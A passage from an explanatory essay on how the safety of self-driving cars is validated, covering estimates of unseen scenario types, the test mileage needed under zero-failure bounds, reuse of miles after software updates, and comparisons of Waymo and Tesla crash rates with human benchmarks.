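De Haan and colleagues reduced causal confusion by letting the learner act in its environment or ask an expert what to do in chosen situations. *Prioritizing Perception-Guided Self-Supervision* (2025) lists other remedies, including randomly hiding the car's past motion during training and rewarding the system for its results in a closed-loop simulation, but still calls the problem a persistent challenge. Each remedy can make a network rely less on misleading cues, but a developer cannot use it to prove that the network has stopped relying on them.

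### Estimating the share of events that belong to unseen types

Although nobody can list the missing scenario types, statisticians can estimate how often a car will meet one. They call this chance the *missing probability mass*, and *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen* (2024) traces the classic estimate to I. J. Good and Alan Turing. It needs only two counts:

missing probability ≈ number of types seen exactly once ÷ number of events

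Suppose a developer logs 10,000 traffic events, sorts them into types, and finds that 50 types appear exactly once. The chance that the next event belongs to an unseen type is about 50 / 10,000, or 0.5%.

The formula is based on removing each event from the log in turn and checking whether its type appears among the other 9,999. If it does not, the event would have been new to someone who had seen only the rest. This happens in exactly 50 of the 10,000 trials, once for each type that appears only once in the log.

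If another 20 types appear exactly twice, a standard large-sample approximation gives the estimate a 95% range of roughly 0.3% to 0.7%.

If a car logs one event every 10 miles, 0.5% means it will meet an unseen type about once every 2,000 miles. A fleet driving a million miles a week will meet about 500 such events a week. Many of them will be harmless, but the formula estimates only how often new types occur, not how dangerous they are.

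Good–Turing assumes that the events are independent draws from the same distribution the car will face later. A thousand events from one snowstorm contain much less information than a thousand from different days and places. Data from Phoenix cannot give the missing probability for San Francisco. The labels also have to be right, since one mislabelled event can create a type that seems to appear only once.

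Even for the same car and recordings, the estimate also depends on what counts as a type. If engineers record only the broad manoeuvre, there may be no type that appears exactly once, and the estimate falls to zero. If they add the colour of every car and the exact height of the sun, nearly every event becomes unique and the estimate approaches 100%. Ideally, two events would share a type whenever the driving system treats them alike, but nobody knows these equivalence classes for a learned network.

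A single appearance in the log is also weak evidence that the system can handle a type. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate to types that appear too rarely to rely on. In the example, Good–Turing gives a chance of 2 × 20 / 10,000, or 0.4%, that the next event belongs to a type seen exactly once. Adding the 0.5% chance of an unseen type, a developer who wants at least two examples of every type should expect about 0.9% of events to belong to types with fewer than two.

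Developers usually want to check such an estimate repeatedly and stop testing when it is low enough, but each check is another chance to stop on a misleadingly low number. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound that remains valid however often the developer checks. The method treats each possible value of the missing probability as a claim to bet against. An imaginary bettor gains whenever a test produces no new kind of failure, and the method rules a value out if the winnings from betting against it become larger than luck would plausibly allow.

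Their method counts new failures, so it doesn't need a catalogue of all traffic situations. A failure can be defined as new if existing fixes would not have dealt with it. With this definition, a driving developer has to judge which failures each fix would cover, rather than decide what counts as a scenario type. The researchers tested the method on synthetic data and records of AI coding agents, so its performance on driving data is unknown.

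### Checking whether a catalogue has every type

Hauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2019), in *Did We Test All Scenarios for Automated and Autonomous Driving Systems?*, address the same gap with the coupon collector's problem, the question of how many random draws it takes to complete a set. They start with the known scenario types and how often each appears in recorded driving. They then add an imaginary type with a chosen probability, reduce the other probabilities slightly to make room, and simulate random draws until every type has appeared. They repeat the simulation many times and take the number of draws that is enough to complete the set in 99% of the runs.

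For an invented set of 45 motorway event types, 46,561 events were needed if the imaginary type makes up 1 event in 10,000. A developer who had recorded 50,000 events and found no other type could be 99% confident that the catalogue is not missing a type that common. If the imaginary type makes up 1 event in 100,000, the number needed rises to 512,982, about eleven times as many. The number of known types had little effect on the result, provided that they were all more common than the imaginary one.

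Ruling out missing types above a certain frequency does not limit the combined frequency of the rarer ones. A thousand types that each make up 1 event in 100,000 are all too rare for the 46,561-event test to rule out, but together they make up 1% of events. Good–Turing is better suited to this case because it estimates the combined share of all unseen types. In a log of 50,000 events, about 300 of the thousand types would appear exactly once, so the estimate would be 300/50,000, or 0.6%. About 600 types would not appear at all, and their true combined share is also about 0.6%.

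Hauer and colleagues acknowledge that the imaginary type's probability is hard to choose in advance and that their method assumes independent events. They also warn that more data from flat country is unlikely to reveal scenarios specific to mountains. The test checks only for missing types, not whether each known type has been tested enough.

In *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions*, Roßberg, Neumeier and colleagues (2025) applied the test to the highD motorway recordings, using a network to group the scenarios automatically. They had to choose the number of categories themselves, and found a trade-off between grouping quality and the amount of data needed to call the catalogue complete.

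### The heavy-tail argument

Developers commonly test a system by driving until something goes wrong, fixing the problem and driving on. Koopman's 2018 slides use two imaginary worlds to show when this method works. In both, an unsafe surprise occurs once every million miles on average, and the developer tests for a billion miles.

| | Few kinds of surprise | Many kinds of surprise |
|---|---|---|
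| Number of kinds | 100 | 100,000 |
| How often each occurs | Once per 100 million miles | Once per 100 billion miles |
| Seen in a billion test miles | Nearly all, about 10 times each | About 1% |
| Miles per surprise after fixing all those seen | Very many | 1.01 million |

When there are many kinds of surprise, finding and fixing about a thousand problems makes the car only 1% better. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* (2018), a post on Koopman's blog, concludes that simply repeating a cycle of driving, failing and fixing might never make the car acceptably safe if real surprises are distributed this way.

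Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on one of the slides. The real distribution has to be measured, and a developer's own log can help. In the world with few kinds of surprise, almost every kind recurs during the billion miles. In the world with many kinds, about 990 of the 1,000 surprises are the only one of their kind, so Good–Turing predicts that 99% of future surprises will also be new. Developers could publish how often their surprises repeat, which would be more informative than the number of problems they have fixed.

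The argument also assumes that each fix removes one kind of surprise. A learned system might do better than that, because training on one flooded street could improve its driving on others, but it might also do worse. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, Koopman cites a failed attempt to train Waymo's cars to stop for school buses. He speculates that end-to-end learning makes bad driving behavior harder to correct, but says the cause is still unclear.

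Many of the rare cases he describes are combinations of ordinary things. At a fixed stop sign, a car should stop, let a pedestrian standing beside the sign cross, and then go. If the person is a road worker holding the sign on a pole, the car should wait until the worker turns it to "slow". Training data may contain thousands of pedestrians, poles and stop signs but no examples that show this difference.

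### Sifakis's case against coverage

In conventional software, testers can check that they have run every line or every logical branch. Joseph Sifakis, a co-author of the autopilot experiments, argues in *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) that neural networks have no comparable criterion, because nobody can meaningfully analyse their internal structure. Tests can reveal faults in a network but cannot prove that it has none.

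He also rejects two common substitutes. He argues that simulated miles have no technical value unless the developer can show how they correspond to real ones. He also argues that testing only the worst cases fails because a system can pass a hard case and fail an easier one, as happened in the autopilot experiments. Mühlenstädt and Bause report a related criticism from the research literature, that the usual methods of choosing parameter values provide no systematic way to decide what coverage would be meaningful.

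The argument is convincing against any claim that tests have covered everything. The contrast with conventional software is weaker than it sounds, because running every line of a program does not prove it correct either. The stronger guarantee comes from mathematical verification against a specification, which a modular car's learned perception also lacks. Sifakis also accepts a statistical aim, since he wants criteria for selecting scenarios that cover all hazardous situations "with a high degree of probability", based on data from real roads.

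### Whether low total risk is enough

The usual reply is that safety has never required complete coverage, since human drivers also meet situations they have never seen. On this view, safety depends on the total risk, which is determined by how often each type of event occurs, how likely the car is to fail in it and how much harm would follow. A developer can therefore leave a gap in coverage if it adds little to the total risk. Koopman accepts this framing and says the question is whether developers can catch enough rare cases for people to accept the remaining risk.

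It is hard to show that the remaining risk is low. In the earlier example, a car met an unseen type once every 2,000 miles, or 5,000 times in 10 million miles. If the developer allows one serious crash from unseen types over that distance, the car can crash in at most 1 of every 5,000 such events. The 50 types that appeared once in the log give some evidence, because each was new when the car met it. But even if the car handled all 50 safely, the usual 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 6%, which is 300 times the allowed rate.

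Developers can make better use of limited testing if they weight coverage by risk. *Do Not Forget the Obvious RISC* (Hüger, 2026) gives more weight to conditions that are severe, plausible, hard to detect and likely to attract too much trust. Hüger applied this weighting to 1,000 camera frames and a small pedestrian detector, and chose 200 frames for closer inspection. Of these, 98.5% contained a pedestrian that the detector missed in one of the listed risk conditions, compared with 34.0% of 200 frames chosen at random.

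That comparison makes the method look better than it is. A frame could count only if it belonged to a listed condition, and 634 of the 1,000 did not, so a random selection could be expected to score no more than about 37%. The method also could not supply frames that the data lacked. Only 0.2% of the original frames showed night and 0.3% showed glare, and the chosen 200 included two night frames and none with glare. Hüger's protocol usefully requires testers to report such limited evidence alongside the results, but they can do this only for conditions that somebody has listed.

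A low average can also hide failures that happen together. *Dealing with Edge Cases in Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (Koopman, Kane and Black, 2019) points out that cars in a fleet share the same software defects and can meet the same blizzard or Halloween costumes on the same day. A developer therefore cannot assume that a new problem will cause only one or two crashes before engineers fix it. Koopman's *Can Computer Drivers Act Like Humans in an Emergency?* considers a power cut that disables all of a city's traffic lights. If 98% of 1,000 robotaxis cope, the other 20 still fail at the same time.

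Who bears the risk also matters, because a car could reduce total crashes while hitting more children near schools. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, calls a reduction in net statistical harm "only the starting point". Low total risk is still a more realistic target than complete coverage. Developers can estimate it without a list of scenario types by counting crashes over the miles a fleet has driven, though the estimate applies only to the software and traffic of those miles.

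## How many test miles would be needed

A developer who counts crashes instead of listing scenarios needs to know how many miles make the count convincing. Death rates are the hardest to estimate because deaths are rare. Crashes in the United States kill about 1.1 people per 100 million miles driven, so a self-driving car could be several times as dangerous as a human driver and still cover millions of miles without killing anyone.

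### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a car causes deaths at a constant average rate of λ per mile, and nothing that happens in one mile affects the next. The number of deaths in *n* miles then follows a Poisson distribution, so the chance of no deaths is e^(−λ*n*).

The tester wants enough miles that a car no safer than human drivers would probably not get through them without a death. For 95% confidence, such a car may have at most a 5% chance of a clean record. Setting e^(−λ*n*) to 0.05 and solving for *n* gives the general formula:

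miles needed = −ln(1 − confidence) ÷ target rate

In 2013 the US rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Dividing −ln(0.05), or about 3.0, by this rate gives the distance the car needs to drive without a death, about 275 million miles. NHTSA (2026), the US road safety regulator, estimates a rate of 1.10 for 2025, which gives 272 million miles. Its *Traffic Safety Facts Crash Stats* (2026) estimates a rate of 0.99 for the first quarter of 2026, which would raise the requirement to 303 million. But winter quarters tend to have low rates, so the full-year figure is the better benchmark.

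"95% confidence" means that a car with the same fatality rate as human drivers has at most a 5% chance of passing the test by luck. It does not mean that a car that passes is 95% likely to be safe. Cars that are safer than human drivers can also fail. A car with half the human fatality rate has only a 22% chance of covering 275 million miles without a death, and one with a tenth of the human rate still fails about a quarter of the time.

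A developer can allow for one death if the test covers 435 million miles, but must choose this rule in advance. If the developer planned to drive 275 million miles and extends the test to 435 million only because somebody died, a car with the same death rate as human drivers has a 7.6% chance of passing instead of 5%.

The requirement falls to 64 million miles at 50% confidence, a level that carmakers sometimes use for components, and rises to 422 million at 99%.

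### The RAND study

Kalra and Paddock made this argument well known in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They calculated how many miles a fleet would need to drive for each of three purposes, with separate figures for deaths, reported injuries and reported crashes. The years in brackets are for a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour.

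| Purpose | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Injuries (77) | Crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show with 95% confidence, from a clean record, that the rate is no higher than the human one | 275 million (12.5 years) | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Estimate the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion (400 years) | 125 million | 51 million |
| Show that the rate is lower than the human one, if it is really 20% lower | 11 billion (500 years) | 161 million | 65 million |

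For the second row, an estimate accurate to within 20% requires observing about (1.96 / 0.2)², or 96, deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate. The mileage in the third row gives an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. The required mileage grows quickly as the car gets closer to human performance. If the car were only 5% better than human drivers, the developer would need 215 billion miles.

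Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before release. At the time, Google's whole fleet had 55 cars and had driven 1.3 million autonomous miles. Waymo passed 200 million miles in February 2026, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). The smallest figure in the deaths column is now within reach of a large operator. The conclusion about release still holds, because the operator collects most of those miles after release, while carrying the public.

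### Counting injuries or crashes instead

Injuries are about 70 times as frequent as deaths, and reported crashes about 170 times, so the test mileage needed to measure their rates is lower by the same factors. A developer can show a low crash rate within months, but it is difficult to draw a conclusion about deaths from that result.

The claim would hold if the automated car had the same ratio of deaths to crashes as human drivers, about 1 to 174. Suppose instead that it has half as many crashes but one death per 50 crashes, because it avoids minor bumps but occasionally fails to see something at high speed. It would then kill 1.9 people per 100 million miles, 74% more than human drivers. After 20 million miles, the developer would have counted about 19 crashes, compared with 38 for human drivers. That is clear evidence of fewer crashes, and there is a 68% chance that nobody would have died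 yet.

Serious and minor crashes differ among human drivers. An opinion piece in Transport Topics (2015), a trucking newspaper, points out that 36% of fatal truck crashes in 2012 happened at night, compared with 18% of truck crashes that only damaged property. Knipling, in *Naturalistic Driving Events*, objects more strongly to studies that pool hard braking, swerves and other near-misses. He argues that nobody has shown that these pooled events represent serious crashes, and that they are probably invalid as evidence about causes. He was writing about tired truck drivers, but the objection is at least as serious for a learned system, whose failures may not resemble human ones.

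The human figures for minor events are also less certain. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 60% of the most minor events and 25% of injuries are missing from the statistics. Correcting for this raises the human crash rate from 190 to 382 per 100 million miles.

Injury counts are a reasonable compromise because they accumulate fast enough to be useful and measure a real harm, even if they predict deaths poorly.

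### Four assumptions

The formula is only as good as the model behind it, which requires independent miles, a constant rate, representative roads and an unchanged system.

Miles driven by one fleet are not fully independent, because the cars share the same software defects. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, found that assuming independence when test results are correlated is cautious in some cases but not in others. In some scenarios, a record with no failures should inspire less confidence than a record with a few, possibly because a long run without failures may only mean that the tests were very similar.

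The risk per mile varies, since rain and darkness make driving harder. This has little effect on the calculation if the test has the same mix of conditions as later service, because the formula then applies to the average risk.

An unrepresentative mix of driving conditions weakens the evidence much more. Suppose wet nights make up 10% of service miles but only 1% of a 275-million-mile test. Driving those 2.75 million wet-night miles without a death shows only that the car's death rate on wet nights is below 109 per 100 million miles. Since wet nights are 10% of service miles, they could add up to 10.9 deaths per 100 million miles to the car's overall rate, which is ten times the overall human rate.

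The last assumption is that the car stays the same throughout, which hardly any developer of a learned system would accept.

### What an update does to the old miles

Retraining can change how a network behaves in any situation, so a strict tester would treat every release as a new system and restart the mileage count from zero. A fleet that drives 15 million miles a month would need about 18 months on one frozen release to reach 275 million miles, and the developer would want to replace that release long before then.

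Starting from zero is also less strict than it looks when a crash prompted the update. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites a 1997 finding by Littlewood and Wright that it is more conservative to keep the failure and the earlier successes in the record and assume that the fix changed nothing. If a car causes a death after 50 million miles and engineers then correct the software, starting from zero requires another 275 million miles without a death. Keeping the death in the record requires another 385 million, for a total of 435 million. Starting from zero is stricter only if the car had driven more than 160 million miles before the death.

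At the other extreme, a developer can count in full every mile the old version drove. This is justified only if the new version is certainly no worse.

Bayesian methods let a developer count part of the old release's mileage towards the new one. They begin with a *prior*, a statement of how likely each possible death rate is before the test, and update it with the results. In the simplest version, the developer gives each old mile a weight between 0 and 1. If the old release drove 275 million miles without a death and each counts half, the new release needs another 137 million. The weight is hard to choose. In *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025) found no standard method for turning knowledge of earlier systems into a prior, and they warn that even small software changes can shift behaviour significantly.

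*Conservative Bayesian inference* was developed to avoid inventing such numbers. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) ask the assessor for only a few beliefs that can be defended. Many priors fit those beliefs, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the claim.

In their main example, the engineering goal is a car 100 times safer than human drivers. An assessor who is already 90% sure that the car meets the goal needs 69 million clean miles to be 95% sure that it is at least as safe as human drivers. An assessor who is only 10% sure beforehand needs 476 million, far more than the RAND figure.

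The reduction in test miles depends heavily on that 90%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this confidence could come from simple backup systems that contain no machine learning and that engineers can verify by ordinary methods. The same figure would be hard to defend for an end-to-end network on its own. The reduction also disappears if somebody dies during testing. For a stricter claim of about 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles, the same assessor needs 186 million miles if there are no deaths, but 3.9 billion if there is one.

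The method also applies to updates. Suppose version A has driven its 69 million clean miles and the developer releases version B. The assessor must also state how sure they are that B is no worse than A. The least favourable prior leaves only three possibilities, and the table shows how A's clean record changes their probabilities.

| Possibility | If 99% sure that B is no worse | If 80% sure |
|---|---|---|
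| A and B both meet the goal | 89% → 94% | 70% → 74% |
| A and B are both slightly worse than human drivers | 10% → 5% | 10% → 5% |
| A is almost perfect, but B is slightly worse than human drivers | 1% → 1% | 20% → 21% |
| Clean miles B still needs for 95% confidence | 19 million | 177 million |

A's miles count against the possibility that both versions are poor, since a poor version A would probably have killed someone. They cannot count against the possibility that A was excellent and the update spoiled it, because an excellent A would have had the same clean record. With 20% doubt about the update, no number of miles on A can raise confidence in B above 78%. (Zhao and colleagues read the last figure off a graph as around 170 million; their formula gives 177.)

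So B needs more miles than A did, despite A's good record. Ignoring A's record and assessing B from scratch would bring the figure back to 69 million miles only if the assessor had independent grounds for being 90% sure that B meets the goal.

The result depends on how sure anyone can be that an update did no harm. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) applies a similar method to an easier change, moving the same car from winter to summer driving. Data support its 90% confidence, since adverse scenarios make up 14% of winter driving and 9% of summer driving. Even so, 1,000 clean winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

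No comparable statistic exists for a retrained network. The developer would have to argue from scenario tests, and passing those is weak evidence about nearby cases the tests did not include. A backup system that stays the same across releases might help by keeping the overall death rate low and steady while the network changes. Zhao and colleagues mention this argument but add that changing the network also changes the errors the backup has to catch. Until developers can measure the effect of retraining directly, the defensible course is to give the old miles very little weight and keep the old crashes in the record.

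### Ways to cut the mileage, and their price

Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce the road testing needed to assess residual risk. They start from the zero-failure formula, which also appears in an annex to ISO 21448, and use automatic emergency braking as their main example. Continental, a parts supplier with an interest in shorter tests, funded the work, and two of its employees co-wrote the paper.

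The clearest way to reduce the test mileage is to count the dangerous behaviour instead of the harm it causes. When a car brakes for no reason, the driver behind usually manages to stop. If only 1 false braking in 100 causes a rear-end collision, the acceptable rate of false braking is 100 times the acceptable rate of such collisions, and the mileage needed falls by a factor of 100. This works only if the 1 in 100 figure is right, which is harder to establish for a system that drives all the time, because its own driving affects how often another vehicle is close behind.

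Other methods make different trades:

| Method | How it saves miles | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Separate trigger and response | Testers measure how often an obstacle appears and how often the car misses it, each by the quickest means | Results from an older system may not apply to the new one |
| Redundant channels | If two channels must both fail, each needs much weaker proof | Shared faults undo the saving, and testers need to see inside the system |
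| Sequential testing | The test can continue after a failure instead of restarting | It beats the shortest fixed test only if good systems often fail it |
| Difficult routes | The car meets more hazards per mile | Nobody has shown how to convert the results back to ordinary driving |
| Extreme value analysis | Testers estimate the frequency of crashes from how close the near-misses came | The answer depends heavily on how they measure closeness |
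| Replaying old recordings | New software processes sensor data from earlier drives | New sensors make the recordings unreliable, and traffic changes |
| Scenario tests | Testers concentrate on demanding situations | No accepted rule converts scenarios into miles |

Redundancy helps little with a single network, because it has no independent channels. Extreme value analysis suits an end-to-end system better, because testers can measure the distance to a pedestrian from outside the car. In earlier studies, its estimates matched real collision statistics with much less driving than the zero-failure test requires. But it assumes that near-misses and crashes lie on one continuous scale, so Knipling's objection also applies. A network that fails to detect a pedestrian may hit one without any earlier near-misses.

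Betschinske and colleagues conclude that none of the ten methods can fully replace road testing. They also quote a draft of ISO/TS 5083 suggesting that level 3 systems need about as much test driving as current level 2 systems. That figure seems to reflect a judgement about what developers can afford. It does not follow from the formula, because a system without a constantly watching driver needs stronger proof.

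A developer can also gather the evidence in stages. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* describes *confidence bootstrapping*, in which the first deployment is small enough to limit the possible harm and grows only as the system accumulates miles without incident. This limits how many people are exposed to risk while there is still little evidence, but it does not reduce the number of miles needed.

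### Supervised miles

Most developers collect their early miles with a human ready to take over, and companies that sell driver assistance systems collect nearly all of theirs that way. A crash then happens only if the system makes a dangerous error and the human does not correct it in time, so the crash count measures the system and the human together.

Suppose supervising drivers catch 99 of every 100 errors that would otherwise kill someone. After 275 million supervised miles without a death, the zero-failure bound covers only the errors the drivers miss. The system itself could still make up to 109 potentially fatal errors per 100 million miles, 100 times the human death rate. If the drivers caught only half the errors, the same record would be much stronger evidence of the system's safety. A developer cannot work out what share of errors the drivers catch from the mileage alone.

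Recording interventions as well as crashes gives a better picture of a driving system. In 2016, when Google said that humans had caused all of its test cars' accidents, Fortune (2016) noted that the test drivers had intervened 13 times to prevent the cars from causing an accident.

It is still incomplete, because drivers also intervene when they don't need to. If a driver brakes and no crash follows, that does not show that braking was necessary. Reconstructing what the car would have done often means simulating how other road users would have responded too. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity* points out that the result depends on the model and may be inconclusive. The paper also considers a monitor that decides when to intervene. It shows that if the monitor's failures are logged without separating missed dangers from false alarms, even an assessor who tries to use the log cautiously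 can make dangerously optimistic claims.

In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) fitted curves to the falling intervention rate over 51 months of Waymo's road tests, during which Waymo kept updating the software. In their 2020 paper, they recommend using forecasts from such curves for planning but argue against using them for decisions about safety.

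For a level 2 product, the combined record of driver and system is the right thing to measure, because customers will also supervise the system. But the test drivers have to be comparable to those customers. A trained operator may catch errors that an ordinary owner would miss, so a clean record with professional drivers can overstate the car's safety even under supervision.

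## Comparing crash rates with human drivers

Once a fleet has driven enough miles to establish a stable crash rate, evaluators have to choose a human rate to compare it with. This is hard because human drivers and operators of driverless cars report crashes very differently.

### How a wrong benchmark reverses the result

American operators of automated driving systems must report crashes to NHTSA, and until June 2025 they had to report almost any contact. In 41% of the collisions with vehicles or objects that Waymo reported, each vehicle's speed changed by less than 1 mile per hour. Crash statistics for human drivers, however, come from police reports. Drivers generally have to file one only for an injury or for more than about $1,000 of damage, and many don't file even then.

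The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, examined the 50 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver up to the end of 2024 (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026, *Rise of the machines*). Human drivers in the same urban areas, excluding motorways, had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles.

| Waymo crashes counted | Number | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers |
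|---|---|---|---|
| All reported crashes on public roads | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |
| Only those a person would probably have reported to the police | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |

The first row counts Waymo crashes as minor as a scraped bumper but only police-reported crashes for human drivers, which makes Waymo's cars look nearly twice as dangerous. For the second row, the three researchers read the operator's description of every crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police if the car had no expensive sensors or well-known brand. They included the "maybe" cases in Waymo's count.

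These judgements are subjective, but only large errors in them would change the conclusion. Waymo would match the human rate only if it had about 203 police-reportable crashes, which would mean the researchers were wrong to exclude 139 of the 308 reports they left out.

### What else has to match

A comparison can also mislead if it counts crashes for human drivers but crashed vehicles for the fleet. In 2022, American police recorded about 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles over 3.2 trillion miles. That is 1.9 crashes per million miles but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. An operator counts each of its own cars that crashes, so the right human benchmark is 3.3. A fleet with 2.5 crashed vehicles per million miles has a rate about a quarter lower than that benchmark, but it would appear about a third higher than the human rate if compared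 with 1.9.

NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so the true number is about 1.47 times the police count. Waymo applies this correction to its human benchmark for injury crashes. Without it, Waymo's current 82% reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%. Nobody has a similar estimate for crashes that set off an airbag, so Waymo leaves that benchmark uncorrected, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

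Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that tow-aways work poorly as a severity threshold for robotaxis, although they seem objective. Only the automated car was towed in 791 crashes, while only the other party's vehicle was towed in 159. Operators tow a car that cannot resume driving itself, even if the damage is slight.

The human crash data should also come from similar roads, because crash rates differ greatly between cities and between districts of one city. Waymo uses police data from the counties where it operates, leaves out motorways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It cannot adjust for time of day, because the data on human mileage are annual averages.

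Vehicle age is another possible bias, since new cars have better brakes and warning systems. The reinsurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, compared liability claims over 25.3 million driverless miles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* reports that Waymo had 88% fewer property claims and 92% fewer injury claims than the general driving population. Against the newest human-driven cars, the reductions were 86% and 90%, so vehicle age explains little of Waymo's advantage.

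Because all of these benchmarks include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, they are suitable for judging whether robotaxis reduce crashes on today's roads. A careful, sober driver is a harder standard to meet, but researchers cannot easily calculate a crash rate for such drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive.

### Waymo's record

By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, mostly in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles, with smaller shares in Austin and Atlanta. The counts below are calculated from the rates, percentage reductions and number of crashes avoided on Waymo's safety data page. The intervals come from the exact Poisson method, which Waymo also uses for its crash rates.

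| Outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected at the human rate | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts include crashes that other drivers caused. The intervals allow for chance only, and an error in the benchmark could be much larger.

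In San Francisco, the estimated reduction in crashes depends heavily on the choice of human benchmark. Waymo's benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, which makes its own rate of 0.67 a 90% reduction. Teoh and colleagues found a human rate of 1.27 for the wider urban area, including Oakland, or about 1.87 after the correction for unreported crashes. Using that corrected figure would cut the reduction to about 64%, which is still large. Waymo's benchmark is probably the closer match, because its cars drive mainly in the dense parts of the region, but much of the 90% depends on how the benchmark weights those districts.

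Deaths are harder to judge because Waymo says it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result, and it does not report fatal crashes separately. In Teoh and colleagues' data, about 2.2 human-driven vehicles were in fatal crashes per 100 million miles. This is higher than the national death rate partly because one fatal crash often involves several vehicles. At that rate, human drivers would have been in about 6 fatal crashes over Waymo's mileage, though the expected number is probably lower because Waymo does much of its driving on slow streets.

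The three crashes in the table's top row include any that were confirmed fatal, but the published totals do not show how many were. If none were fatal, that would be strong evidence that the fleet has a lower death rate than human drivers. Three fatal crashes would be unremarkable, because a fleet with the human rate has a 15% chance of three or fewer.

### Checks on Waymo's figures

Waymo's researchers have published its method in two peer-reviewed papers. The first found 80% fewer injury crashes over 7.1 million miles. The second, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), covered 56.7 million miles and divided the crashes into 11 types. Jang notes that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections. The overall reduction in injury crashes has stayed close to 80% while the mileage has grown almost fortyfold, although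 Waymo has refined its benchmark during that time.

The IIHS study is the most useful outside check because it used a different benchmark and its own sorting of crashes. The 68% reduction it found has a 95% interval of 60% to 75%. Waymo's cars hit another vehicle from behind 91% less often than human drivers did. Other vehicles hit them from behind 40% less often, but the interval for that result just includes zero difference. Results varied by city, from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco and slightly more in Austin, where Waymo had only two crashes.

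This check still depends on Waymo for the mileage and for the descriptions of the crashes. Jang used a language model to classify such descriptions from all operators. The model identified only 7 of the 26 crashes in which the automated car was the striking vehicle according to the recorded points of contact. Operators write the descriptions, and their wording seems to make their cars look like the ones that were hit. Jang therefore used the contact points to study rear-end crashes, and still found that the automated car was the striking vehicle far less often than a human-driven one.

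Empty cars also complicate the comparison, because fewer people can get hurt in a crash. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS comparison, 31 had nobody inside. Jang found that 28% of driverless crashes caused an injury, compared with 66% of crashes involving human drivers. Counting only occupied driverless cars raised the first figure to 44%, so empty seats explained about 42% of the gap. Waymo replies that its airbags fire whether or not anyone is in the car, and airbag crashes have fallen by as much as injury crashes. This is good evidence against the suggestion that empty seats explain most of the reduction.

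### What the record means for other end-to-end systems

Waymo's 271 million miles were driven with many software releases, including the older modular system and the current end-to-end one. Waymo does not publish crash rates by release because splitting up the miles would make each rate less certain. We therefore cannot tell how many of the miles were driven by an end-to-end system, or whether the change made the cars safer.

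The cars also have help that some end-to-end systems lack. They carry lidar and radar as well as cameras, and they can request information from a remote worker when they encounter something unusual. Quartz (2026) notes that they drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance. Their crash rate is good evidence that a service with learned software at its centre can have few crashes, but weak evidence about a camera-based system that must drive on unmapped roads, because nobody has measured what Waymo's rate would be without the maps, the lidar or the remote workers.

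Data from other driverless operators could provide the missing comparison, but those operators are not required to report their mileage. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that this makes it impossible to know how often their vehicles crash.

### Tesla's figures for supervised driving

Tesla has logged far more miles than Waymo, and its system is closer to a single end-to-end network. Tesla publishes crash rates for this system, called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. In November 2025 it claimed about 5 million miles per major collision, compared with a US average of about 699,000 (O'Kane, 2025, *Tesla releases detailed safety report after Waymo co-CEO called for more data*). Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* reports a later update of 830 major collisions in about 4.4 billion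 miles, or one every 5.3 million miles.

With 830 crashes, chance hardly affects the rate. The dispute is about the "US average" that Tesla compares FSD with, which is partly calculated from Tesla's own cars. Tesla divides the miles driven by all American vehicles by the number of vehicles in a federal sample of crashes in which at least one car was towed away. That sample cannot be split by road type in the way Tesla needs, so Tesla estimates separate highway and city rates from the pattern among its own manually driven cars. It also estimates the US rate of minor collisions from its own cars.

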